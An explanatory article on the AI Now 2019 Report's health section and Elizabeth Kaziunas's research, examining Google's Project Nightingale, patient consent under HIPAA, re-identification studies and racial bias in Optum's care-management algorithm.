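# Elizabeth Kaziunas and the AI Now 2019 Report on AI in health care

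## Who Elizabeth Kaziunas is and what the 2019 report says about health

Elizabeth Kaziunas is a researcher in human-computer interaction and health informatics at Indiana University Bloomington. She studies how health care's growing reliance on data affects patients, family carers and clinics. She and fifteen co-authors wrote the *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe et al., 2019) on the social effects of artificial intelligence. The AI Now Institute, then at New York University, published it in December 2019. The report makes twelve recommendations to lawmakers, companies and researchers. It criticises data deals between technology firms and hospitals, biased clinical algorithms, software that claims to read emotions, and the automated monitoring of workers. Section 2.6 covers health, and five of the recommendations bear on it.

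### Her career and AI Now

Kaziunas earned degrees in English literature and religion before she turned to information studies. As a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, she interviewed people in Flint, Michigan, who had diabetes, high blood pressure or kidney disease about how they managed health information. In a profile from those years by the university's School of Information (UMSI), she called the sharing of health data "a complex social issue for patients as much as a technological challenge". Her ProQuest profile also lists a Michigan project on the information and emotional support needed by carers of children with bone marrow transplants.

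Kaziunas's 2018 thesis criticised large "patient-centred" systems, which follow the routines of the clinic, and fitness trackers, which treat health as individual self-improvement. She argued that neither design leaves much room for the way people with chronic illness depend on relatives, machines and local services, and that designers should instead attend to what she called "lived health".

She then joined AI Now as a postdoctoral researcher and led its Algorithmic Care Project, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes as a multi-year study of AI in behavioural health (the American term for mental health and addiction care). She is now an assistant professor of informatics at Indiana University. On her university page, she calls herself an interpretivist researcher, meaning that she observes and interviews people to learn what a technology means in their lives,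 rather than measuring its effect as a clinical trial would.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded and led AI Now. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) listed AI Now's research areas as bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labour and automation, and safety and critical infrastructure, but not health. The report had no health section either, though its first recommendation, for sector-by-sector regulation, listed health first among its examples. The annual reports based their recommendations on reviews of a year's research, lawsuits, journalism and protest, and involved no experiments.

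Kaziunas was an author of both the 2018 and 2019 reports, as were eight of her nine 2018 co-authors. The 2019 report lists its authors in nearly alphabetical order and does not identify who wrote which part. Section 2.6 is connected to her work in two ways, though neither proves that she drafted it. Its note 452 cites one of her studies, and the section warns against diagnosing depression from social media, a practice she later examined with Varoon Mathur, another of the report's sixteen authors.

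### Care work in Jackson, Michigan

The study in note 452, *Precarious Interventions* (Kaziunas, Klinkman and Ackerman, 2019), is an ethnography, a study of people in their own surroundings. The researchers looked at how residents of Jackson, Michigan, a small industrial city, coped with behavioural health problems from day to day, following their dealings with clinics, health policies, local resources and social circles. They found serious gaps in the delivery of care. They also found that people did much informal work, often invisible to the health system, to manage their needs despite poverty and cultural concerns.

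The paper uses "ecologies of care" to mean the whole arrangement that supports a person, including the clinic, family and friends, community agencies and local know-how. People have to create and maintain this arrangement, and in Jackson they did so despite what the paper calls "infrastructural brokenness", such as stigma and the difficulty of getting treatment nearby.

The city was meanwhile trying to build a community health record. *'Co-construction' of community infrastructure to reduce health disparities*, a set of slides by Klinkman, Nease and Toll, describes a shared information project in Jackson that is very probably the same one. The city had 33,534 people, in a county of about 160,000 where unemployment was above 11 per cent and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, covered 39 per cent of children. The planners wanted to connect the medical record system with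 the agencies that handle housing, food and other social needs. In a pilot, care managers in medical practices referred 95 cases to a navigator at 2-1-1, a telephone line for social services. The referrals listed 240 needs, led by money, followed by housing, food and insurance, and then transport. Another 67 needs were identified during the process, bringing the total to more than three per referral, few of which a doctor could treat.

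Kaziunas and her co-authors used the city's project to draw a lesson for designers that they called "precarious intervention". A new system enters an already fragile arrangement and can only partly repair it. Designers should therefore ask who does the work that keeps care going, and what different people risk when they "engage" with a project, since the risks for a hospital differ from those for a patient in crisis. Klinkman was helping to build the local system, which gave the researchers both a close view of it and a stake in it.

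An ethnography of one city cannot show how common these gaps are elsewhere, but it can identify kinds of care that a clinical database misses. An electronic health record (EHR), the medical history that a provider stores on its computers, mostly shows what the provider did. It does not record a neighbour's help, or an appointment that a patient never made because they could not afford the bus fare. An AI model trained on such records therefore has no data on either.

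### Her work since 2020

Kaziunas later applied the same line of thought to AI itself. In *Disordering Datasets*, Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas (2022) examined three text datasets that researchers use to train and compare programs for detecting mental illness from language. The first holds more than 10,000 essays by schoolchildren from the 1950s and about 4,000 that the same people wrote at around age 50, and the task is to predict psychological health from the childhood essay. The second holds 1.5 million posts by 10,000 users of the discussion site Reddit, for predicting suicide risk. The third holds about 3,000 tweets from each of 600 Twitter users, for identifying users with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The three authors closely read samples of the data, along with the documentation, papers and talks of the research community that used the datasets.

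They object that this community treated mental illness as a signal to extract from noise, and lost the circumstances that give the words their meaning. In the Twitter data, software estimated one user's age at about 33, but that user wrote of serving in Vietnam and being diagnosed with PTSD in 1980. The dataset's creators used estimated age and gender to match people who reported a diagnosis with comparable people who did not, so errors this large would spoil the comparison. This one account shows that the age estimate can be badly wrong, but not how often it is.

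In the Reddit example, many of the people posting already knew they were ill and had looked for help but found no care they could afford or trust. Mathur and colleagues ask what happens after a program flags as high-risk a person who has spent months unable to find a psychiatrist who takes their insurance, and making the program more accurate would not answer that question.

There is also a case for building such datasets. Trained clinicians are scarce, patients do not always admit suicidal thoughts to them, and social media covers the long stretches between appointments. Mathur and colleagues quote researchers who see a trade-off between privacy and the duty "to act on information that saves lives". They also credit the datasets' creators with removing names, requiring ethics approval from anyone who wanted access and, for the Reddit data, bringing in the American Association of Suicidology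 for oversight. The paper covers three shareable datasets from a single community, partly because companies keep their own data private. Its method does not test whether the programs work, and the paper is strongest in asking what a correct prediction would be used for.

*Care Frictions* (Burgess, Kaziunas and Jacobs, 2022) presents three case studies of people with different chronic conditions whose own needs clashed with clinical best practice. Burgess and colleagues argue that much of what designers of health technology tend to call "noncompliance" is legitimate work by patients, and that designs which treat it as a fault can do social and emotional harm. Kaziunas's most recent papers in the bibliography *Elizabeth Kaziunas* are one from 2024 on family meal technologies and one from 2025 on food allergy and social media.

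### The argument of section 2.6

The health section of the 2019 report, reprinted in KHIT Blog's *The 2019 AI Now Institute Report* (2019), makes a broader argument than any of these studies. It begins with the ways AI was already being used outside the laboratory. Hospitals used it to support diagnosis, insurers to score people's health risks, social media companies to predict self-harm, and government agencies to help allocate medical resources. Millions of people also wore wrist devices that used AI.

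The report acknowledges that much of this aims to improve health, and that some of it works. By 2019, machine learning could accurately detect certain skin cancers and diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. But the report says that researchers had published little about how AI affects patients' outcomes or their experience of care. It is right to separate accuracy from outcomes, because a program may read a photograph of the retina correctly and the patient may still lose their sight if treatment doesn't follow.

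Training AI models requires a great deal of data, and technology companies had begun to draw conclusions about health from walking, food shopping, sleep and menstruation. The AI Now 2019 Report argues that, as a result, both "health data" and health care now include more of ordinary life. It uses the term "algorithmic health infrastructure" for the data, cloud computing and models that AI in health depends on, along with the institutions that control them.

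Those institutions are increasingly technology firms. The report names Google, Microsoft, IBM, Apple, Amazon and Facebook as parties to data partnerships, which give a firm access to a health organisation's patient data. Its main example is Project Nightingale, Google's partnership with the hospital group Ascension. The report adds that obeying the law may not be enough to protect patients. The main US law is HIPAA, which sets privacy and security rules for health information that providers, insurers and their contractors hold. Hospitals can often share de-identified data, meaning records without names and other identifying details, but researchers had shown that they could link two such datasets to build a fuller history of the same patient.

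The report then moves from firms' access to data to their power over care, for which it has less evidence. The partnerships were real, and some had led to lawsuits or federal inquiries. The claim that firms would go on to shape treatment was mostly a warning, drawn largely from doctors. European and North American radiology societies had cautioned that AI might nudge clinical decisions towards profit or quality targets without benefiting the patient. They also expected hospital managers to treat radiologists themselves as data.

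The AI Now 2019 Report also cites doctors and medical organisations. Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges told politicians not to expect AI to solve all the health system's problems. The American Medical Association had adopted a policy on "augmented intelligence", a term that presents the software as an aid to doctors. Eric Topol, a physician and AI researcher, doubted that AI would cure clinician burnout unless doctors organised to make it do so. These sources better support an argument about who should decide how AI is used in health care than an argument for stopping its use. None of them opposes AI in medicine in the passages the report uses, and Topol thought it could make care more human.

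The report points out that they are also mostly physicians and ethicists from Europe and North America. It calls for including patient groups, family carers, nurses and community health workers because of faults in how health data had been collected and used. Medical image collections had left out darker skin, and a program from the company Optum had treated past use of medical services as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for need, although people skip care for reasons such as poor insurance or work. More data of the same kind would not fix the Optum program's fault. That requires someone who knows why the records look as they do, which is the kind of knowledge the Jackson study was meant to gather.

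### The recommendations that touch health

| No. | What the report recommends |
|---|---|
| 1 | Regulators should ban affect recognition in decisions that shape people's lives and opportunities. |
| 4 | Research on AI bias should look past technical fixes to the politics and consequences of a system's use. |
| 6 | Workers should have the right to contest exploitative and invasive AI, with the help of unions. |
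| 10 | Algorithmic impact assessments should cover climate, health and geographical displacement. |
| 12 | Lawmakers should require informed consent for any personal data that goes into health-related AI. |

Affect recognition is software that claims to detect emotions or other inner states from the face, voice or gait. The AI Now 2019 Report recommends banning its use in important decisions, and recommends a moratorium on facial recognition until stated conditions are met. Recommendation 6 addresses algorithmic management, the use of software to set, monitor and enforce the pace, pay or schedule of work, in hospitals and other workplaces. In recommendation 12, informed consent means that a person agrees after learning the risks and benefits and has a chance to withdraw.

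Recommendation 10 builds on the algorithmic impact assessment, a review of an automated system's likely social effects made before anyone uses the system. AI Now had published a design for public agencies to use in 2018. The 2019 report recommended that these reviews go beyond bias, discrimination and due process to include effects on health. As worded, the recommendation covers any automated system that affects health, including a program that sets the pace of work in a warehouse as well as medical software.

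Canada's federal government had already done part of this. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to assess an automated decision system before using it. The assessment grades the system partly by its likely effect on people's health or well-being. But the directive applies only to federal departments' decisions, and the provinces are responsible for most hospitals, so it doesn't cover a diagnostic program in a typical hospital.

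## Google, Ascension and consent to the use of patient data

Project Nightingale was the code name for work that Google's cloud division began in 2018 for Ascension, a Catholic non-profit chain of some 2,600 hospitals, clinics and other facilities. It is the main example in the health section of the AI Now 2019 Report. The public learned of the project on 11 November 2019, about a month before the report came out, when the Wall Street Journal published an article by Copeland (2019) that drew on internal documents and people familiar with the work.

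### What Ascension handed over and what Google built

Ascension moved patient records to Google's cloud with names and dates of birth still attached. The records included lab results, diagnoses and hospital stays, and amounted to a complete health history. At least 150 Google employees, some from the Google Brain research division, already had access to much of the data. Copeland reported that nobody had told patients or their doctors.

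Writing for Google, Shaukat (2019) explained in *Our partnership with Ascension* that the company would move Ascension's databases to its cloud, supply Google's office software and build tools for doctors and nurses. The tool at the centre of the dispute was a search program for EHRs. Feinberg (2019), the head of Google Health, wrote in *Tools to help healthcare providers deliver better care* that the average American health system has 18 separate record systems and that the program would bring a patient's records together on one searchable screen. Ascension (2019) also spoke of "exploring" AI to improve the quality and safety of care. The documents Copeland saw went further and described software that would single out individual patients and suggest changes to their treatment.

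According to Copeland, Google had not charged for its engineers' work because it hoped to sell similar products to other health systems. Ascension wanted better care and faster records, but it also hoped to mine the data for chances to order more tests or earn more from patients. This plan is the closest the case comes to supporting the radiologists' fear that AI would nudge care towards profit, though it doesn't show that anyone's treatment changed. Google disputed part of the financial account. Shaukat wrote that Google was charging Ascension under a commercial contract, and Google (2019) told US senators in writing that it paid nothing for the data. The accounts are compatible if Google billed for storage and software but not for its engineers' time.

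Three days after the Journal's story, the Guardian published *I'm the Google whistleblower* (2019), by an anonymous member of the project team. The writer had joined the project with enthusiasm and expected the technology to help doctors, but objected that patients did not know about the transfer and could not opt in or out, and that no one on the team seemed to know what Google planned to do with the data. The whistleblower had also posted hundreds of images of internal files online. The Irish Times' *Project Nightingale*, a reprint of the Guardian's news story, quoted notes of a meeting at which an Ascension employee worried about people downloading patient data.

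Google replied that the work was no secret, but this defence is weak. Shaukat cited a July 2019 earnings call, but the sentence quoted from it mentions only that Google's AI was helping organisations "like Ascension", not that the work involved patient records. Ascension had briefed clinical leaders and held webinars for staff, so some doctors probably knew about the work, but patients did not.

Google told the senators that, in the search pilot, employees whom Ascension had individually approved could see identifiable records to configure and tune the system, which logged their access. In Health Data Management's *Feinberg defends Google’s patient data practices with Ascension*, Feinberg compared the cloud to a warehouse to which only Ascension had the key, but that comparison describes only how the data was stored.

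Google's strongest answers were about how it used the data. It told the senators that it had built and validated the search tool before the pilot, without Ascension's records, and that no identifiable patient information went into the underlying models. Its agreement also barred it from combining the records with people's search or location histories. The AI Now 2019 Report, by contrast, says that Google received the records partly to develop AI that it could sell to other health systems. Copeland writes more carefully that Google hoped to reuse the framework. A firm can learn how to build a product at one hospital and sell it to another without transferring any patient's data. The contract might settle the matter, but Google called it proprietary and repeatedly qualified its answers to allow for anything else the agreement permitted.

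The search tool, later named Care Studio, began with a small group of clinicians in Nashville and Jacksonville. In February 2021 Ascension was expanding the pilot to about 200 clinicians, according to KFF Health News' *Ascension Says It's Expanding Test Of Controversial Google Tool* (2021). The trial was small compared with the number of records involved.

### Why nobody had to ask the patients

HIPAA lets a hospital use a patient's record without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include quality improvement and much of the hospital's administration. The hospital may hire a contractor, which the law calls a business associate, to do this work. The two must first sign a business associate agreement (BAA), which limits what the contractor may do with the records and requires it to follow HIPAA's security rules. The contractor doesn't need patients'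 consent for work that the hospital could do without it.

In *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data*, a news article for the American Medical Association, O'Reilly described such agreements as a long-standing and legal way to share identifiable data. Google and Ascension signed theirs in August 2018. Privacy experts consulted by the Journal also thought the arrangement appeared legal.

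Google told the senators that patients do not opt out of a billing service or a hosted record system, and that letting them opt out of the Ascension project would make doctors search separate systems for a chart. This is a good argument for storage and search, where the patient's own doctor needs the result, but a poor one for developing a new product, which the patient's care does not depend on.

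HIPAA makes a similar distinction. A contractor that wants to use identifiable records for its own research generally needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. But if the BAA allows it, the contractor may de-identify the records itself, and HIPAA then places no limit on their use. Google listed de-identified data among the materials it uses to build health models, but did not tell the senators whose data it was.

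### The number of records and the federal inquiry

The AI Now 2019 Report puts Google's access at "hundreds of thousands" of records, which is far too low. Copeland reported that Google staff could see data on tens of millions of patients. According to the Guardian story in The Irish Times, about 10 million files had already moved, and the total would reach 50 million or more patients in 21 states by March 2020. Later writers have often treated the planned 50 million as a completed transfer, but even 10 million is more than ten times what the report's phrase can mean. Google would not give the senators a number and referred them to Ascension. The HIPAA Journal reported that the senators found Google's answers incomplete.

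The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, opened an inquiry within days. Its director, Roger Severino, said that it would look into "this mass collection of individuals' medical records", according to The Hill's *Federal inquiry opened into Google health data deal*. The department seems never to have announced a result. *Addressing Bias, Privacy, Security, and Patient Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Healthcare*, a review of AI guidelines, reports that the department found no HIPAA violations, which would fit what the experts expected. A journalist requested the inquiry's papers in July 2021 (Feathers, 2021, *Project Nightingale investigation documents*), and the last status the department gave for the request was "In Process".

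Even if the inquiry did clear both companies, the report's broader argument that complying with HIPAA may not protect patients still holds. *Google's Project Nightingale highlights the necessity of data science ethics review* (Schneble, Elger and Shaw, 2020) concludes that such projects need their own ethics review. Google's similar deal with Mayo Clinic caused much less trouble. Mayo signed a ten-year partnership in 2019 and emphasised that any patient data it shared would be de-identified, according to KFF Health News' press round-up, *With 'Project Nightingale,' Google Amassing Health Care Data On Millions Of Patients* (2019).

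### The lawsuits over Chicago and the Royal Free

The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google de-identified records for research on predicting hospital patients' outcomes. The records kept the dates of treatment and some free-text notes. A former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued both institutions in June 2019, arguing that Google could identify him by combining those dates with location data from his phone. The AI Now 2019 Report quotes this allegation.

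A trial judge dismissed Dinerstein's lawsuit in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 because he had not shown an injury. A lawyer explained in Report on Patient Privacy (2023) that the appeals court regarded re-identification as hypothetical and never decided whether a HIPAA violation would have broken the hospital's promises to Dinerstein.

In 2015 and 2016, London's Royal Free hospital trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, identifiable records on 1.6 million patients without their explicit consent. The records were for Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The journalist Hal Hodson revealed that they covered five years and went well beyond kidney health, including HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions. The trust estimated that kidney injury affected about one patient in six, according to *Private by default*, a legal study of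 how courts treat patient data. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, by Hodson and the legal scholar Julia Powles, criticized the deal's design, what the public was told about it and the oversight by public bodies. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated in 2017, and the trust had to commission an audit.

The patients' lawsuit also failed. The High Court struck it out in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. One person had brought the claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, so it could rely only on facts true of every one of them, including those whose records held nothing sensitive. The courts therefore saw no realistic prospect of proving that everyone had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Neither the American nor the British courts approved the underlying deal, but their rulings leave patients with little chance of compensation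 unless they can show a particular harm, which is difficult when they don't know where their data went.

### How de-identification can fail

The Chicago claim depended on whether someone can put a name back on a de-identified record. The AI Now 2019 Report cites two studies from 2019 on related questions.

Hejblum and colleagues wanted to join research datasets that described some of the same patients but contained no names or birth dates. They represented each patient as a row of yes-or-no entries, one for every diagnosis code, and calculated the probability that two rows, one from each dataset, belonged to the same person. A shared rare diagnosis counts for more than a shared common one, and the method tolerates some disagreement between the rows. They tested it on simulated data and on real records of people with rheumatoid arthritis from a large hospital network. The two real datasets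 covered about 26,700 and 5,700 patients, giving some 150 million possible pairs. The method performed well, and better than the standard technique.

This was a favourable test because both datasets came from the same network and often recorded the same visits. Linking records does not name anyone, but it produces a longer, more distinctive history, which makes a patient easier to identify if another source supplies the name.

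The MRI study came closer to naming people. Schwarz and colleagues, at Mayo Clinic, photographed 84 volunteers who had previously had a head scan. They reconstructed each volunteer's face from the scan, which captures the skin as well as the brain, and used commercial face-recognition software to match the reconstructions with the photographs. The top match was correct for 70 of the 84, or 83 per cent, and the right person was among the top five matches for 80. Someone trying to identify a stranger's scan would have to search far more than 84 photographs, and would make more mistakes. Researchers can also blur or remove the face before they share a scan.

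So removing names does not guarantee anonymity, although neither study measured how often anyone re-identifies patients in practice. The risk matters more because, according to *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data*, organisations under HIPAA frequently sell de-identified data that buyers can still link into profiles of individuals. Criticism of Nightingale did not depend on this risk, because its records still included patients' names.

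### The argument for recommendation 12

The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) page reprints the full text of recommendation 12, which calls on lawmakers to require informed consent for any personal data used in health AI. The recommendation contrasts doctors and researchers, who ask for informed consent before a treatment or study begins, with AI developers, who commonly build training sets by scraping whatever is publicly available. It argues that without stronger protection, AI in health would amplify historic injustices.

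The report's account of medical practice is right for surgery and drug trials but overstated for records. Hospitals use records for audits and billing without asking patients, and ethics boards often waive consent for research on old files. A consent rule for AI alone would be stricter than the rule for an ordinary statistical study of the same files, and the report does not explain why. The point about scraping fits the Twitter and Reddit datasets that Kaziunas later examined, but not the records that Ascension, Chicago and the Royal Free supplied under contract.

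The argument is weakest where it moves from injustice to consent, because a model can produce unfair results even if everyone in its training data agreed to be included. The recommendation also doesn't specify whether "personal data" includes de-identified records. If it does not, the rule would not cover the Chicago deal or most commercial trade in health data. The recommendation's closing sentence is more modest than its headline, calling for better approaches to consent and more research into their effects.

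### Objections and replies

Public health has long used some data without consent. The World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on surveillance say that people are obliged to contribute when a programme needs complete data and protects it properly, and that consent is then not ethically required. Some ethicists ask whether patients have a similar civic duty to share records for medical AI. The Research Data Alliance's *Guidance on Informed Consent in AIDV* (2024) cites this debate and calls for a re-examination of existing consent models. But the duty comes with conditions. An epidemic register serves the public and is overseen by a public authority, whereas a company that makes a search tool is accountable to its owners and customers, though the tool may do some good. The public health argument shows that the word "any" makes the recommendation too broad, but there is still a good case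 for requiring consent when a company develops a commercial product.

Refusals can also make the data less representative, which can bias models built on it. In 2009, Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that asked 161,604 patients in total for access to their medical records, and about two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction, so researchers cannot simply correct for the difference in advance. An opt-out system would probably lose fewer people. But collecting records without meaningful consent also puts the data at risk. According to *Social license for the use of big data in the COVID-19 era*, England abandoned care.data, a plan to collect family doctors' records, after resistance from the public and health workers. Many people support sharing when the use benefits the public, the process is open and they trust the institution.

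The argument that sharing patient data could save lives is harder to dismiss. In Harvard Business Review's *Why Google's Move into Patient Information Is a Big Deal* (2019), supporters of the Ascension deal imagined doctors applying the collective experience of treating a condition to every new patient who has it. If that worked, some patients could die because of a delay. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* tested a similar hope at the Royal Free. It compared patients' outcomes before and after Streams arrived, with a second hospital for comparison, and found no step change in kidney recovery or in survival at 30 days. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula rather than machine learning, so this result is only weak evidence about what AI might do, but it suggests that a claim of benefit needs evidence before it can outweigh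 consent.

The objection that consent leaves control where it was seems the most serious, because it comes from the report's own argument about algorithmic health infrastructure. Even if every Ascension patient had signed a form, Google would still have run the cloud and designed the tool. A sick person with only one hospital nearby also cannot bargain. Consent does force a company to disclose what it is doing, and it gives patients a way to leave. The whistleblower's other proposals, an independent watchdog and limits on use that last 10 or 20 years, are more useful for the problems consent doesn't solve. A sensible law would probably combine these with required consent for product development, and let hospitals store and search records without asking patients.

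### The law in late 2026

American federal law still does not require what recommendation 12 asks for. HIPAA does not cover period-tracking apps, internet searches or wearable devices, as Jennifer Oliva explained in a September 2026 article on Techdirt. Hospitals can share identifiable records under a business associate agreement, and HIPAA's limits do not apply to de-identified records.

Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, requires a company to get consent before it collects health data beyond what a service needs, separate consent before it shares the data, and signed authorisation before it sells them. Individuals can sue companies that violate the act. But the act exempts de-identified data and information that HIPAA already protects, so it would not have stopped Nightingale.

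The European Union has chosen a different model, which relies on permits and an opt-out rather than consent in advance. Its European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's own care, apply from March 2029. A company that wants records to train a medical algorithm will have to apply to a public body for a permit and work on the data inside a secure computing environment. It will not receive patients' names, and it may not use the data for advertising or to set insurance terms. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may override the opt-out for certain public purposes.

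Technology companies have meanwhile moved further into health care. Hughes (2026) reports in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* that in November 2026 Google launched a version of its Gemini AI for health organisations that automates clinical and administrative tasks. A hospital can give such a tool access to its patient records under a business associate agreement (BAA), as Ascension did, without asking its patients.

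OpenAI asks patients directly, through ChatGPT Health, which it introduced in January 2026 and which lets users in the United States connect their medical records to its chatbot. Users must choose to make the connection and can later remove it, and OpenAI said at the launch that it would not train its foundation models on these conversations. These choices meet the recommendation's tests of prior approval and a chance to withdraw, though a settings screen is a poor substitute for discussing the risks with a clinician. HIPAA also generally stops applying to the copied records once a patient sends them to a consumer app. A user in Washington can still rely on the state's act, but most states have no equivalent.

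## The Optum algorithm that chose patients for extra care

The AI Now 2019 Report's main example of a biased clinical algorithm is a program from Optum, a health services company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Health systems and insurers used the program to help decide which patients should get extra care, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Requiring patients' consent would not have prevented this bias.

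Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the mistake and traced its cause in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* and reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The paper does not name the program's maker, but the AI Now 2019 Report does.

### How a score led to extra care

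Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

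Optum's program used a year of a patient's insurance claims to calculate a risk score for the following year. It used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. If the score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolling them.

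Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had no contact with the algorithm's maker until they had finished the analysis.

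### The gap in illness at the same score

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Measurements also showed that, among people with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. These results make it hard to attribute the gap to differences in how doctors record diagnoses.

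The researchers then simulated a selection without the gap. They took the white patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Among those marked automatically for the programme, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure is a benchmark calculated from the illnesses patients turned out to have, and none of the retrained programs in the study came close to it.

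### Why predicting cost produced the gap

The program learned to predict a patient's total medical cost in the coming year, using cost as a proxy for need.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the scores for calibration, which asks whether Black (B) and white (W) patients with the same score R go on to have the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were more ill than white patients at the same score. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicts cost well must underestimate how ill Black patients are.

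Suppose Ann and Beth both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, all equally severe. Ann has a salaried job and lives near a clinic, so she keeps her appointments, and her care costs $9,000 a year. Beth loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she skips most visits, and her care costs $5,000. The program correctly forecasts both costs. If the hospital assigns a nurse to everyone with a forecast above $8,000, only Ann gets one. If Black patients are more often in Beth's position, the program will pass over more of them, even without data on race.

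The paper suggests two sets of reasons for the real difference in spending. Poorer patients face obstacles such as transport, work and childcare even when they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. The hospital's data could not show how much each contributed.

### The report's account, and whether more data would help

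The AI Now 2019 Report says that the score was based on the number of health services a patient used. This is close, but the score was a forecast of cost, which the program made from claims data that included those services. Service use and cost do not always rise together. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients but more emergency visits and hospital stays. Their average cost was higher, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. They cost less only when compared with white patients who were equally ill.

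This case supports the report's broader claim that more data cannot always correct bias. When the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 patients, it found the same bias. More claims records would have helped the algorithm predict Beth's $5,000 in costs more precisely, but she still would not have been chosen for extra care.

Finding this kind of fault may not take much data either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model learns from each group's data, on the same choice between predicting cost and predicting illness. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, was enough to identify the less biased target.

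The report also mentions the shortage of darker skin in medical image collections, which is a different problem and one that more data can help fix. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested existing diagnostic programs on a more varied set of photographs and found that the programs did worse on dark skin than on light. Further training on these photographs closed the gap.

The best-known evidence on AI cancer treatment advice concerns IBM's Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the news site STAT described internal IBM documents that reported unsafe and incorrect recommendations and attributed them to training on a small number of invented cases. The documents are evidence of poor training and testing, but they provide little evidence about racial bias.

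### What a change of target achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the hospital's data in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients each program placed at or above the 97th percentile.

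| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the algorithm's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group chosen for extra care. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters much more to a manager who wants the programme to save money than to one who wants it to reach the sickest people.

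According to the paper, Optum confirmed the bias and then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the rest of the program the same. In the national data, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The researchers and the company then agreed to continue the work, unpaid, to put better measures of health into a later version. The paper reports a successful trial but does not show that hospitals received a corrected product.

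The study also tested whether doctors corrected the score, since a maker could argue that it only advises them. Doctors at this hospital corrected little of the error, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

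### Recommendation 4 and the limits of a technical fix

The Optum study is a difficult case for recommendation 4, that research on AI bias should look beyond technical fixes. The researchers removed most of the measured bias by changing one part of the program, without new laws or reform of American health insurance. A patient like Beth could benefit from such a change within a year, while equal access to care might take decades.

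The AI Now 2019 Report would probably treat the choice of target as a social judgement. Claims data cannot determine whether a scarce nurse should go to the patient who will cost most, the one most likely to need an emergency room or the one with the most illnesses. The paper largely agrees, describing the choice of target as perhaps the most important decision in building such a program, and one that requires a deep understanding of health care. The industry's own tests had missed the problem because they relied on the same assumption. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared ten widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

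The second part of the reply is that unequal access remains after the fix. A better target can move Beth up the list, but it creates no extra places on the programme and does not pay her for the day she spends at the clinic. It may also miss some patients like her, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses. If Beth has never had a kidney test, the new algorithm will count two illnesses instead of three. In a 2020 Nature commentary, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint beside the study, Kusner and Loftus warn that an algorithmic solution can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They see a danger sign when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in a model.

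That warning is a reason to keep looking for problems after a technical fix, but not to delay the fix. Recommendation 4 is sound if it means that researchers should study how people use a program and whom it leaves out, as well as how it works. Fieldwork like the Jackson study can help with that. If the recommendation means that technical work on bias matters less, the Optum case is evidence against it.

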